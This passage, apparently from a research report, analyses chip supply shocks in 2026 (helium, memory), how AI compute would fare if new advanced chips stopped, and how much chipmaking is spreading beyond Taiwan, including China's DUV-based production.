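The Iran war's disruption of helium supplies did not cause a crisis in chip production. After ten weeks, Hutcheson found no measurable effect on the industry's sales or output (*The Iran War's Helium disconnect Update*). In June, the chipmakers Infineon and STMicroelectronics also reported no effect on production (Petroni and Orru, *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*). In November, a chemist quoted in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) had not heard of any plant closing. The closest thing to a shortage it reported was at Polar Semiconductor, a small chipmaker in Minnesota, where one of three helium suppliers had begun to ration deliveries.

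Spare capacity absorbed about half of the blow. Algérie360 reports that before the war helium producers could supply 7.3 billion cubic feet a year, while buyers wanted 6.2 billion. Qatar's output was about 2.2 billion. Without it:

7.3 − 2.2 = 5.1 billion cubic feet, or 1.1 billion less than buyers wanted

The world was therefore short of about 18 per cent of the helium it needed, rather than a third. Producers could cover some of this from storage. Linde, the largest industrial gas company, opened a salt cavern in Texas in 2025 that holds more than 3 billion cubic feet. A full cavern could in principle have covered the whole shortfall for more than two and a half years, but Petroni and Orru don't say how full it was.

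Andrei Quinn-Barabanov of the credit-rating firm Moody's told Petroni and Orru that chip output held up mainly because chipmakers could outbid nearly everyone else for the remaining helium, as Epoch AI had expected. If chipmakers kept buying their usual quarter of the world's helium and nobody drew on storage, other users would have had about 24 per cent less. Some faced larger cuts. Hindustan Times reported that Airgas, an American supplier, told one customer in March to expect at most half its usual helium, at a higher price.

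TSMC needed to buy less helium anyway, because its fabs recover 80 to 90 per cent of what they use. At 85 per cent, a fab buys 15 units for every 100 it uses, so its stocks last almost seven times as long as they would without recycling.

By July, the United States had replaced Qatar as the main supplier of helium and similar gases to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to customs data in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026). Chipmakers could switch quickly because helium from Texas works as well as helium from Qatar once a supplier has purified it. This second source was enough to get them through the shortage, although helium itself is hard to replace. Neon might do the same job, but the physicist Moses Chan told Marketplace that it could cost 10,000 times as much.

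### What the war cost chipmakers

In April TSMC warned that the war might reduce its profits. In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said that some chemicals and gases would probably become more expensive, but it was too early to say by how much. Huang did not expect production to suffer in the near term, because TSMC had stockpiles and bought from several suppliers in different regions.

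TSMC's gross margin then rose from 66.2 per cent in the first quarter to 67.7 per cent in the second, slightly above the top of its forecast. TSMC credited the rise to lower costs and busier fabs, and its executives did not mention the Middle East in their prepared remarks that July. The margin fell to 66.4 per cent in the third quarter, while net profit reached a new high. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes the lower margin to the new 2nm chips.

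The war may still have cost TSMC something. Hutcheson reports that GlobalFoundries, which makes less advanced chips, told investors to expect the war to lower its margin by about half a percentage point in each remaining quarter of 2026. An equivalent loss for TSMC would be about $200 million in the second quarter, and savings elsewhere could easily have hidden it.

Electricity was potentially a bigger problem than helium. QFC says Taiwan normally gets about a third of its liquefied natural gas from Qatar, and in April the government had secured supplies until at least the end of May. The fabs evidently kept their power, since TSMC's revenue grew by 12 per cent in the second quarter. Its margin also rose that quarter, so its electricity costs probably didn't double. Doubling the 2024 bill would have added around $750 million a quarter, or nearly 2 per cent of revenue.

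The disruption isn't over. In October, Qatar's gas shipments through the strait reached their highest level since the war began, but that was only 30 per cent of the pre-war volume, according to Steptoe's *How The US-Iran War Is Shaping Qatar's Future* (2026). Mint's *US-Iran war* reported in December that Qatar's energy minister expects the two damaged gas units to return in mid to late 2029. Russia also restricted helium exports in April, and China temporarily banned them on 10 July. In *China's temporary helium export ban*, Hsiao (2026) took the Chinese ban as a sign that Beijing expected a long shortage.

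Buyers do not always learn from a shortage. Taiwan nearly doubled its reliance on Qatar while South Korea was looking for more suppliers. The United States finished selling its federal helium system to a private company in 2024, then declared helium a critical material in October 2026, according to *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026). When supply is plentiful, a reserve looks like a waste of money, and governments and companies are tempted to do without one.

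### A shortage that AI caused

The memory shortage of 2026 is a different kind of disruption, caused by demand rather than a breakdown in production. AI companies wanted more memory than the world's factories could make. The kind they want, high-bandwidth memory, takes about three times as much wafer capacity as ordinary memory for the same amount of storage, according to Micron. Each stack made for an accelerator therefore displaces a larger amount of memory for phones and computers.

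The market research firm IDC estimates that long-term supply agreements and AI orders now take up about half of the available memory capacity. IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise by about 29 per cent in 2026. It expects shipments of both phones and personal computers to fall by about 14 per cent in the same year and to fall again in 2027 (Android Authority, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, December 2026).

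People who buy cheap phones are losing the most. IDC expects manufacturers to sell about 180 million phones for under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. Some of the decline will come from prices rising above $200. The rest will come from manufacturers making fewer phones, because memory is a large part of the cost of a cheap phone and its buyers can't pay much extra.

TSMC's accounts show the same shift. In the second quarter, its revenue from smartphone chips fell 4 per cent while revenue from high-performance computing rose 20 per cent. C.C. Wei blamed some of the weakness in consumer markets on rising component prices, and said he was jealous of a memory company's 86 per cent gross margin.

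AI companies have also had to wait for memory, but they have mostly displaced other buyers. In this they resemble the laptop makers of 2020 more than the carmakers. They should therefore be safer in a moderate shortage, because phone makers would lose supplies first.

A shortage caused by demand uses up the spare capacity and stock that would help in a disaster. Helium producers had about 18 per cent more capacity than they needed when the war began. Memory makers now have no spare capacity, and TSMC's packaging plants are so full that in July Wei welcomed competition from other firms. If an earthquake closed a Korean memory fab this winter, no other maker could replace its output, and buyers would have little in stock. The shortage will end when enough new factories open or when AI companies want fewer chips, so buyers have no repair date to wait for.

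### What has never been tested

Multiplying the share of supply lost by the number of months it was missing gives a rough comparison of these events. The stoppage at Spruce Pine removed perhaps 80 per cent of the purest quartz for a little over half a month, or about half a month of world supply. The helium shock has removed up to a third of supply for nine months, or at most three months of supply, and spare capacity made up about half of that. Stocks, rationing and recycling could cover the rest.

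If TSMC lost its advanced fabs for a year, the world would lose about 90 per cent of that year's most advanced chips, or nearly 11 months of supply. The chip industry has never had to replace anything like that much of such a specialised product. The supply chain has absorbed local shocks lasting from days to months, and even a long shortage of a widely produced gas. None of these events removed most of the world's advanced capacity, so their mild effects are weak evidence of what a war over Taiwan would do.

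The buffers that softened past disruptions would also help less if TSMC stopped production. Chipmakers could replace Qatari helium because other producers had the same gas, but no other foundry has TSMC's process, and there is little spare capacity or stock. AI companies could outbid phone makers for whatever advanced wafers other fabs still produced, but, like carmakers in 2021, they would find that most of the available chips were the wrong kind.

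No event has yet destroyed most advanced chipmaking capacity, but the record is too short to show that the risk is small. If such an event had a 2 per cent chance of happening in any year, the chance of getting through the 27 years since the 1999 earthquake without one would be 0.98²⁷, or about 58 per cent. If the yearly chance were 10 per cent, it would be only 6 per cent. The record is therefore good evidence against a disaster that happens about once a decade, but it can't rule out one that happens about once every fifty years.

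## How far AI could go without new advanced chips

If deliveries of advanced chips stopped worldwide for years, the chips already in data centres would keep working, so people could go on using today's AI models and AI companies could still train new ones. But the companies would find it much harder to serve more users or to make each training run larger than the last, because both have relied on a stock of chips that has roughly tripled every year.

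### The chips already delivered

By the end of 2025, customers had bought AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), or 22 million by another Epoch AI count. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the total recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, it will reach the equivalent of about 55 million H100s by the end of 2026.

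According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, these figures compare each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic with an H100's and include chips since retired. Retirements make little difference because most of the stock is new. If the stock grows 2.6-fold a year, 62 per cent of it is less than a year old (1 − 1/2.6) and 85 per cent is less than two years old.

Some of these chips have not been installed yet. If installation takes three months, as Epoch AI roughly assumes, only 16 million of the 20 million were running at the end of 2025. If the backlog is similar today, the computing power in use would still grow by about 25% over the three months or so after deliveries stopped.

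The leading developers could also take over chips from other users. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and the five best-equipped developers had less than half between them. Much of the rest ran smaller companies' models and the recommendation systems behind social media feeds. OpenAI has been quadrupling its computing power every year. If the world's total stopped growing, two companies that started with 20 per cent of it and expanded at that rate would have 80 per cent after a year, with little room left to grow.

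They would have to outbid everyone else, which is expensive. Anthropic has agreed to pay its rival xAI up to $15 billion a year to use all of one data centre, with the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, and part of another.

Training runs could still get somewhat larger too. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI, and Amazon's data centre for Anthropic in Indiana has the power of about 700,000 H100s. If Anthropic used the whole site for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40 per cent of its peak speed, it could perform

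700,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁷ operations

or about five times as many as Grok 4 took. But the leading developers' training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so this is only one year's normal growth.

Users would notice the shortage sooner. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) said that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to process them. The price of renting AI chips had already risen by about 30 per cent that year. Without new chips, AI companies would have to raise prices or ration use until they found ways to run their models with less computing power.

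If supplies of new advanced chips stopped, the chips already delivered could still do an enormous amount of work. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) at once, using leading models. If deliveries stopped a year earlier, the number might be 2.6 to 4.6 times smaller, or between 7 million and 66 million.

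### Breakages and lost growth

Meta published an early record of how often accelerators fail in its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models. It trained the largest of them on 16,384 H100s and logged 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of these, and faults in their high-bandwidth memory caused another 72. If each of the 220 faults had ruined a chip, the yearly failure rate would have been

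220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9 per cent

At that rate, and without spares, about 62 per cent of chips would still be working after five years (0.91⁵).

The rate of permanent failures is probably lower, because engineers can often return a chip to service by restarting or repairing it. But 54 days is too short to show whether chips fail more often as they age, and Epoch AI calls the lifetime of AI hardware controversial. If 3 per cent of chips failed each year, 86 per cent would still work after five years, but if 20 per cent failed each year, only about a third would.

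Companies usually stop using a chip for their most demanding work long before it breaks. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) found that the last of the largest models trained on a leading chip design typically comes 3.9 years after the chip's release. After that, newer chips do the same work for less money and electricity. Without newer chips, owners would have good reason to keep the old ones cool, repair them and run them until they failed.

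Lost growth would matter far more than chip failures. The stock tripled in 2025. If it would otherwise have tripled in each of the next two years, freezing it would leave it at a ninth of its potential size, even if no chips failed. The table adds failures of 9 per cent a year and shows slower growth for comparison.

| Years without deliveries | Chips still working | Compared with a stock that tripled yearly | Compared with a stock that doubled yearly |
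|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 30% | 46% |
| 2 | 83% | 9% | 21% |
| 3 | 75% | 3% | 9% |
| 5 | 62% | 0.3% | 2% |

AI computing power is unlikely to triple every year for five years. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* puts average growth since 2022 at 3.3-fold a year, but that includes the 2023 boom, when the computing power added each quarter was growing about sixfold a year. Since then it has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI doubts that the leading developers can keep expanding at their present pace unless AI starts to speed up growth across the whole economy.

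Some forecasts overstate how much growth would be lost without new advanced chips. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, says the world is on pace to go from 20 million AI chips to about 200 million by the end of 2028. It applies Epoch AI's nine-month doubling time to the number of chips, but Epoch's figure describes computing power, which also grows because each new chip is faster.

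If no new advanced chips were added and 9 per cent of the existing ones failed each year, the world would still have about as much AI computing power after five years as it had in mid-2026.

Counting operations understates what people who use AI agents would lose without new chips. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on Epoch AI's data, says the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while capacity measured in operations grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips have more and faster memory and exchange data more quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 can run eight times as much of this work as the H200, though in a test with one real AI model it ran only about half the predicted amount. Epoch AI expects a smaller gain from the next generation, about 2.2-fold, so missing it would be a smaller loss than missing the last one.

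### Better algorithms

AI companies could make up for some of the missing chips by using the ones they had more efficiently. Barnett collects estimates of how quickly better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. They range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

Even at the low estimate, AI would keep improving during a freeze. If the stock of chips triples each year and algorithms become three times as efficient, AI developers have the equivalent of nine times as much computing power a year later. In a freeze, they would still have almost three times as much. But they would be far behind where they would have been with new chips, because algorithms would have improved either way.

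The 60-fold estimate comes from *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, an online essay about how fast the cost of matching an earlier model's abilities falls. One critic in the discussion thought the cost of reaching a benchmark score could plausibly fall 16- to 26-fold a year, but that such a fall overstated the progress in algorithms. Catching up is also easier than leading, because a later developer knows what is possible and can train on a better model's answers.

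Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

That is a 750-fold fall, or more than 80-fold a year, which is far faster than the average of 47 per cent a quarter given by Roodman (2026) in *The plunging price of thought*. Prices seem to drop fastest soon after a score first becomes possible. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor* reports that the average fall starts at 66 per cent a quarter (about 75-fold a year) and slows to 32 per cent a quarter (about 5-fold a year) after two years.

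How fast costs appear to fall also depends on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of solving problems fell about 25-fold a year on one mathematics test and only 3-fold on another.

The price of using a model can fall while the computing power needed to train it rises. Two common approximations for language models show why:

operations to train a model ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

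operations to run it ≈ 2 × weights, for each token

If a developer halves the number of weights and trains the model on four times as much text, each answer takes half as many operations but the training takes twice as many. Small, cheap models may also have learned from the answers of a much larger model, and their price doesn't include the cost of training that larger model.

Some of the fall in prices also comes from improvements in hardware, which would end under a freeze. New chips have historically offered about 30 per cent more operations per dollar each year. Without that gain, a 13-fold fall in prices would be only 10-fold. Newer chips are also particularly good at running models, which would account for some of the remaining 10-fold fall. Lower profit margins can reduce prices too, without saving any computing power.

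Still, a 10-fold gain in efficiency would help a great deal during a freeze on new chips. A year later, a company could serve the same users equally well with a tenth of the chips, and use the rest to train new models or take on more customers.

Finding more efficient algorithms takes computing power too. Researchers usually try many ideas on small models and repeat the promising ones on larger models, because a trick that halves the computation for a small model may save nothing for a large one. In a freeze, researchers would compete with paying customers for the same chips. The estimates of past progress all come from a period when researchers' computing power grew every year, so they are probably too high if the supply is fixed. However, Barnett points out that AI models capable of doing AI research could speed up this work, and existing chips would be enough to run them.

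### Chips from older factories

If the most advanced fabs stopped but older ones kept running, chipmakers could produce accelerators on older process nodes. Those chips would use more electricity for each operation and usually cost more. The table compares three such chips with the H100. The speed, power and price figures come from *AI chip production*, except those for the V100, which come from Nvidia's specifications for 16-bit arithmetic.

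| Chip | Process node | Speed (H100 = 1) | Power rating | Electricity per operation | Price per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 5nm family | 1 | 700 watts | 1 | 1 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 7nm | 0.35 | 400 watts | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Nvidia A100 | 7nm | 0.32 | 400 watts | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Nvidia V100 | 12nm | 0.13 | 300 watts | 3.4 | not given |

The A100, for example, uses 57 per cent as much power as the H100 (400 watts against 700) but does only 32 per cent as much work, so each operation takes 1.8 times as much electricity. The gap is wider with newer chips. Epoch AI says Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100, so it is between five and six times as efficient as the V100.

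A complete loss of advanced production would rule out 7nm as well and push chipmakers back to something like the V100's 12nm process. They could still make better chips than the V100, because much of the progress since 2017 has come from design. Better design can bring large gains even when the manufacturing process changes little. Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, was about six times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic for the same power as its 2016 P100, which was made on the slightly older 16nm process. The gain came mainly from new circuits built specifically for multiplying tables of numbers.

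AI companies could afford the extra electricity. A data centre uses roughly twice as much power as the chips inside it are rated for, so each H100 accounts for about 1.4 kilowatts, which costs around $1,000 a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Doing the same work on V100s would add about $2,400 a year, while an H100 costs $25,000 to buy. Getting enough power to the site would be a bigger problem. A data centre with a fixed grid connection would do less than a third as much work if it replaced its H100s with V100s, and less than a fifth as much if it replaced B200s.

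Factory space would be another limit. At Epoch AI's growth rate, buyers are adding computing power equal to about 34 million H100s in 2026. Matching that would take around 270 million V100s. If each wafer yields 40 working chips of that size, manufacturers would need 6.7 million wafers a year, enough to fill 11 fabs that each process 50,000 wafers a month. Carmakers and many other customers already use the older fabs. New chip designs would also take years to develop.

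Older chips could therefore replace only part of the lost growth, at least for the first few years. They would be more useful for running models than for training them if they had modern memory, because running a model often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic speed. But if the disaster were in Taiwan, most of the packaging plants that attach this memory would also stop operating.

### Training in many places at once

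AI companies could also train a single model on chips in several data centres. Normally, each chip works on a different part of the training text, and the chips then combine their results to update the model before the next step. A step can take just seconds, so the chips need very fast connections, and companies usually keep them at one site.

This would be far too slow over the ordinary internet. If the model has 70 billion weights of two bytes each, the chips would have to exchange 140 gigabytes after every step, which takes about 19 minutes on a connection of 1 gigabit a second. If each step takes 10 seconds to compute, the chips would be idle over 99 per cent of the time.

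In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, a method that needs far fewer exchanges. Each site trains its own copy of the model for about 500 steps. The sites then share how their weights have changed, average the changes and continue from the updated model. In the example, 500 steps take 83 minutes and the exchange still takes 19 minutes, so the chips are busy 82 per cent of the time. DeepMind's models did about as well as ordinarily trained ones, but none had more than 400 million weights.

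Averaging the copies works less well as sites train alone for longer or more sites join, because the copies drift apart between exchanges. In the basic version of the method, each site also needs enough memory for a complete copy of the model. Barnett notes that regulators could respond by limiting how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have.

The largest training run over the ordinary internet appears to be Covenant-72B, which its developers described in March 2026. It has 72 billion weights and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the formula for training, that took

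6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

or about a thousandth of what Grok 4 took. INTELLECT-1, which the company Prime Intellect trained across three continents in late 2024, had 10 billion weights and used a trillion tokens, or about 6 × 10²² operations. Distributed runs have therefore grown about eightfold in 16 months, roughly as fast as the leading developers' runs, so they haven't been catching up.

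Large companies can do much better with private fibre-optic links between their own sites. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres. In a freeze, ten sites the size of Anthropic's in Indiana could together do a training run ten times as large as one site could, if the links were fast enough.

Distributed training lets companies train AI on chips in many places, but new chips still have to come from the same few factories. It could help someone hide a large training run from regulators, or help companies pool their existing chips after a disaster.

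### If a few chips were enough

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how AI might work like the human brain, expects a much bigger change than any of these. Byrnes thinks a future algorithm might need only about one chip, or even less, to match a person, including in learning continuously from experience.

Capable models already run on so little hardware. The best open models that fit on a single consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less on several tests, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Byrnes's algorithm would also learn on the chip it ran on, whereas today's models do most of their learning beforehand, in training runs that can occupy 100,000 accelerators.

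The human brain is the best evidence that a much more efficient algorithm is possible, since it learns from far less text than a language model needs and uses very little power. It doesn't show that anyone will find such an algorithm soon, or that it would run well on chips designed for today's models. Critics of the idea expect progress to be more gradual, because the first working version of a new technology is usually inefficient. So far, each generation of the most capable AI systems has needed more computing power than the last.

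Gradual progress could eventually have much the same result. If the number of chips needed to train a model as good as today's best fell 3-fold a year, it would take about ten and a half years to go from 100,000 chips to one. At 10-fold a year it would take five years, and at 60-fold less than three. But nobody has seen such rates continue through a 100,000-fold reduction, and by the end the model would be years out of date.

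If Byrnes is right, AI systems would no longer need a growing supply of chips to become more capable, so losing the chip factories would do much less to hold AI back. The five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025. Those alone could run 20 million systems as capable as a person, and if 9 per cent of the chips failed each year, more than 12 million would still work after five years. Companies that wanted hundreds of millions of such systems would still need new chips, and a disaster in Taiwan would be just as bad for phones and cars.

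Governments would lose much of the control that chip factories give them. Limits on training compute rely on dangerous training needing a large cluster. If one chip were enough, a registry that covered 99 per cent of the 20 million chips would still miss 200,000, each able to train and run a system as capable as a person. The hardware that smugglers had taken into China by the end of 2025 could support hundreds of thousands more such systems. Gaming cards might be powerful enough too, and no government tracks them.

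Barnett thinks it would be almost impossible to reverse the discovery of a far more efficient kind of AI, because governments can't recall an idea once people know it. They would have to restrict the research beforehand, perhaps by tracking leading researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work. Barnett thinks relatively few people can advance AI at present, which would make such restrictions easier. They would be much less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

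## Whether chipmaking is spreading to more firms and countries

A disaster in Taiwan would do less harm if factories elsewhere could make the same chips, but governments would then have more factories to watch. Announcements are a poor guide to whether chipmaking is spreading, because a new fab takes years to produce anything. TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on 4 December 2026, but only the first is making chips in volume. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that President Trump said at the ceremony that the company was investing $365 billion there, and that TSMC had to clarify that the figure was still $265 billion.

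### New fabs outside Taiwan

TSMC's Arizona fab has made 4nm chips since late 2024. The 4nm process belongs to the 5nm family, so the fab can make the processors for many of today's accelerators. TSMC expects its Arizona output to grow 1.8-fold in 2026, according to The Standard's *TSMC says global chip market to hit US$1.5 trillion by 2030*.

The second fab shows how slowly production follows construction. Builders finished the structure in 2025. The machines were due to start arriving in the fourth quarter of 2026 (Chen, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, 2026), and mass production is scheduled for the third quarter of 2027 (The Korea Times, *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push*, 2026). Customers also have to test their own designs on the new line before they can rely on it.

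| Fab | Process | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Taiwan | 2nm | Since late 2025 |
| TSMC, first Arizona fab | 4nm | Since late 2024 |
| TSMC, second Arizona fab | 3nm | Third quarter of 2027 |
| TSMC, third Arizona fab | 2nm and the newer A16 | By the end of the decade |
| TSMC, fifth Arizona fab | Not announced | No date |
| TSMC, second Japanese fab | 3nm | 2028 |
| Intel, Arizona | 18A (roughly 2nm) | Since late 2025 |
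| Samsung, Texas | 2nm | 2026–2027 (planned) |
| Rapidus, Japan | 2nm | 2027 (planned) |

Most of these fabs belong to TSMC, so they spread production to more countries without adding a supplier. Intel, Samsung and Rapidus could add suppliers as well as spread production. Intel makes 18A chips mainly for its own products and is looking for outside customers. Samsung already makes 2nm chips in South Korea and agreed in 2025 to make chips for Tesla in Texas. Rapidus, a start-up heavily backed by the Japanese government, made its first 2nm test transistors in 2025 but has not yet shown it can make 2nm chips in volume.

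Winning customers also takes time. In July, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said it takes about five years to learn a chipmaking process, try it out on test chips and build up production. By that estimate, a company that chose Intel today would get large volumes of chips in about 2031. Wei has an interest in discouraging customers from leaving, but few of them have moved quickly.

### What share they will have by 2030

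Forecasters mostly give shares by country, not by company. TrendForce's *Foundry Capacity Market Share of Advanced Process to Decline in Taiwan, Korea* (2024) put Taiwan's share of advanced foundry capacity in 2024 at 66 per cent, South Korea's at 11, the United States' at 10 and China's at 9. TrendForce expected Taiwan's share to fall to 55 per cent by 2027 and that of South Korea, where Samsung is the main producer, to fall to 8.

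Taiwan's decline now looks slower. By December 2025, TrendForce expected Taiwan's share to be about 55 per cent in 2030, according to SemiMedia's *Global chip capacity shifts as U.S. advanced node share seen reaching 28%* (2025). If TrendForce was still using the same definition, it now expected the same fall three years later than before. But it had also raised its forecast for the American share in 2030 to 28 per cent, from 22 per cent that March in *U.S. to Hold Over 20% of Advanced Semiconductor Capacity by 2030* (2025).

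TrendForce's 2024 figures count everything from 16nm down, including many chips too old for a modern accelerator. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) sets the cutoff at 10nm. It expected the United States to reach 28 per cent of advanced capacity by 2032, as Le reported in *Tech war*, but only 14 per cent of capacity across fabs of all ages. IDC (2024) forecast that by 2030 the United States would have 19 per cent of capacity at 5nm and below, the European Union 11 per cent and Japan 9 per cent. The European figure is out of date because Intel has since cancelled its planned fab in Germany. Japan's 9 per cent would have to cover both Rapidus and TSMC's second Japanese fab.

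MIC, a Taiwanese research institute, expects much less movement. It estimates that Taiwanese chipmakers have 83 per cent of their total capacity in Taiwan and 1 per cent in the United States, and that these shares will be 79 and 3 per cent in 2030, according to 聯合新聞網's *資策會：半導體地位穩固 預估2030年境內產能占比79%*. These figures include older chips, whose production will mostly stay where it is. Even so, if a third of the capacity in Taiwan is advanced by 2030 (about 26 of the 79 points) and makes up 55 per cent of the world's advanced capacity, the 3 points in the United States would make up only about 6 per cent. Intel and Samsung would have to provide the other 22 percentage points for the country to reach 28 per cent.

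Intel may have that much capacity if the forecast counts the fabs that make its own processors. Nvidia and Google could make little use of those fabs in an emergency, because their chip designs don't fit Intel's processes. The American capacity that could replace TSMC's Taiwanese fabs may therefore be much smaller than the forecast 28 per cent.

Trump's stated goal is for the United States to have half of the world chip market by 2028, but TSMC may still be installing machines in its third Arizona fab that year. Joe Stockunas, who runs the Americas branch of the industry association SEMI, thinks the United States could reach 40 per cent of the most advanced capacity by the end of the 2030s if the new Texas fabs go ahead. He names the supply of skilled workers as a main difficulty (聯合新聞網, *SEMI美洲總裁：美最先進半導體占比至2030年代末上看4成*). Taiwan's economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, doubts that the United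 States will ever match TSMC's capacity in Taiwan (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity*, 2026).

### What stays in Taiwan

TSMC plans 13 leading-edge and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad, so about 70 per cent of its new plants will be in Taiwan. The Taiwanese plants include two more 3nm fabs in Tainan, due to start production in the first half of 2027 and the first half of 2028, according to Zhang. TSMC is also expanding 2nm production in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, and expects its annual 2nm capacity to more than double in 2027.

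TSMC still develops its processes in Taiwan and starts production there. Arizona is due to get the 2nm process about four years after Taiwan did. The next process, A14, should reach volume production in 2028, but TSMC has given no date for using it in Arizona. It plans a research centre there, but moving the engineers who invent new processes would be a much bigger step.

Packaging is further behind. TSMC began early work on its first Arizona packaging plant only in 2026, and GeekRadar found no opening date or list of the chips it will handle. Until the plant opens, most accelerator processors made in Arizona will still have to go to Taiwan for packaging. Intel may offer an alternative sooner, as some chip designers are considering its packaging technology, EMIB-T.

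Cost doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to TSMC building fabs abroad. Zhang reports that overseas fabs will take slightly less than 2 percentage points off the company's gross margin in 2026, below the range it had forecast. Subsidies still influence where it builds. TSMC secured up to $6.6 billion in American grants and $5 billion in loans for Arizona, and has told Texas officials that a property tax break will help decide whether it builds a $22.6 billion fab in Brazos County.

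### How China makes advanced chips without EUV

China's largest foundry, SMIC, can't buy EUV machines. It prints its most advanced chips with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a wavelength of 193nm. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, put a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. The finest lines a machine can print in one exposure are roughly

line width ≈ 0.3 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

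where the numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. For an immersion machine this gives 0.3 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 43nm, and for a standard EUV machine 0.3 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 12nm.

SMIC gets around this limit by splitting a dense pattern into several sparser ones and printing them in turn, each slightly offset. Two exposures can halve the distance between lines, and four can quarter it. According to bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML*, immersion machines can print 28nm-class features in one exposure and reach 7nm with several, but alignment errors then increase and fewer chips work.

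Small losses from each exposure compound quickly. Suppose a chip has 20 very fine layers and each exposure spoils 1 per cent of the chips. With one exposure per layer, 82 per cent of the chips would survive (0.99²⁰), compared with only 45 per cent with four (0.99⁸⁰). The extra exposures also take up machine time, so a DUV fab needs more machines to process the same number of wafers.

Even so, SMIC can make AI chips in quantity. It produces Huawei's latest accelerator, the Ascend 950PR, on a 7nm-class process called N+3. Huawei is reportedly aiming for about 750,000 in 2026 and expects its AI processor revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to about $12 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Chinese cloud companies want more chips than Huawei can supply. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek has adapted its V4 model to Huawei's chips. Nvidia's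 chief executive, Jensen Huang, says Nvidia's share of the Chinese accelerator market has fallen to zero.

Huawei's output is still small by world standards. Buyers are adding AI computing power equal to about 34 million H100s in 2026. 750,000 Huawei accelerators would make up about 2 per cent of that increase, even if each matched an H100. Huawei's older 910B is about a third as fast as an H100.

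Low yield makes it expensive to expand production. If a wafer has room for 60 large processors and 67 per cent of them work, making 750,000 working processors takes about 19,000 wafers. If only 30 per cent work, it takes about 42,000. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC wants to increase its 7nm and 5nm capacity five-fold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, and to reach half a million a month by 2030. But China has few chipmaking machines of its own with which to meet these targets.

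### The memory bottleneck

Chinese companies may run short of memory before they run short of processors. According to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026), no Chinese company makes high-bandwidth memory in volume yet. Huawei sells accelerators with own-brand memory but hasn't said who makes it. The leading Chinese candidate, CXMT, has begun making early batches of HBM3E, the type used in many accelerators released in 2024 and 2025.

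Chinese buyers stocked up on high-bandwidth memory before the United States cut off foreign supplies. Making 750,000 accelerators a year, with four to eight memory stacks each, would use 3 to 6 million stacks. Even if Chinese buyers had used none of the 7 million stacks that Samsung shipped in December 2024, these would last only one to a little over two years at that rate. Huawei's long-term growth therefore depends heavily on whether CXMT, or its unnamed supplier, can expand.

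### China's own lithography machines

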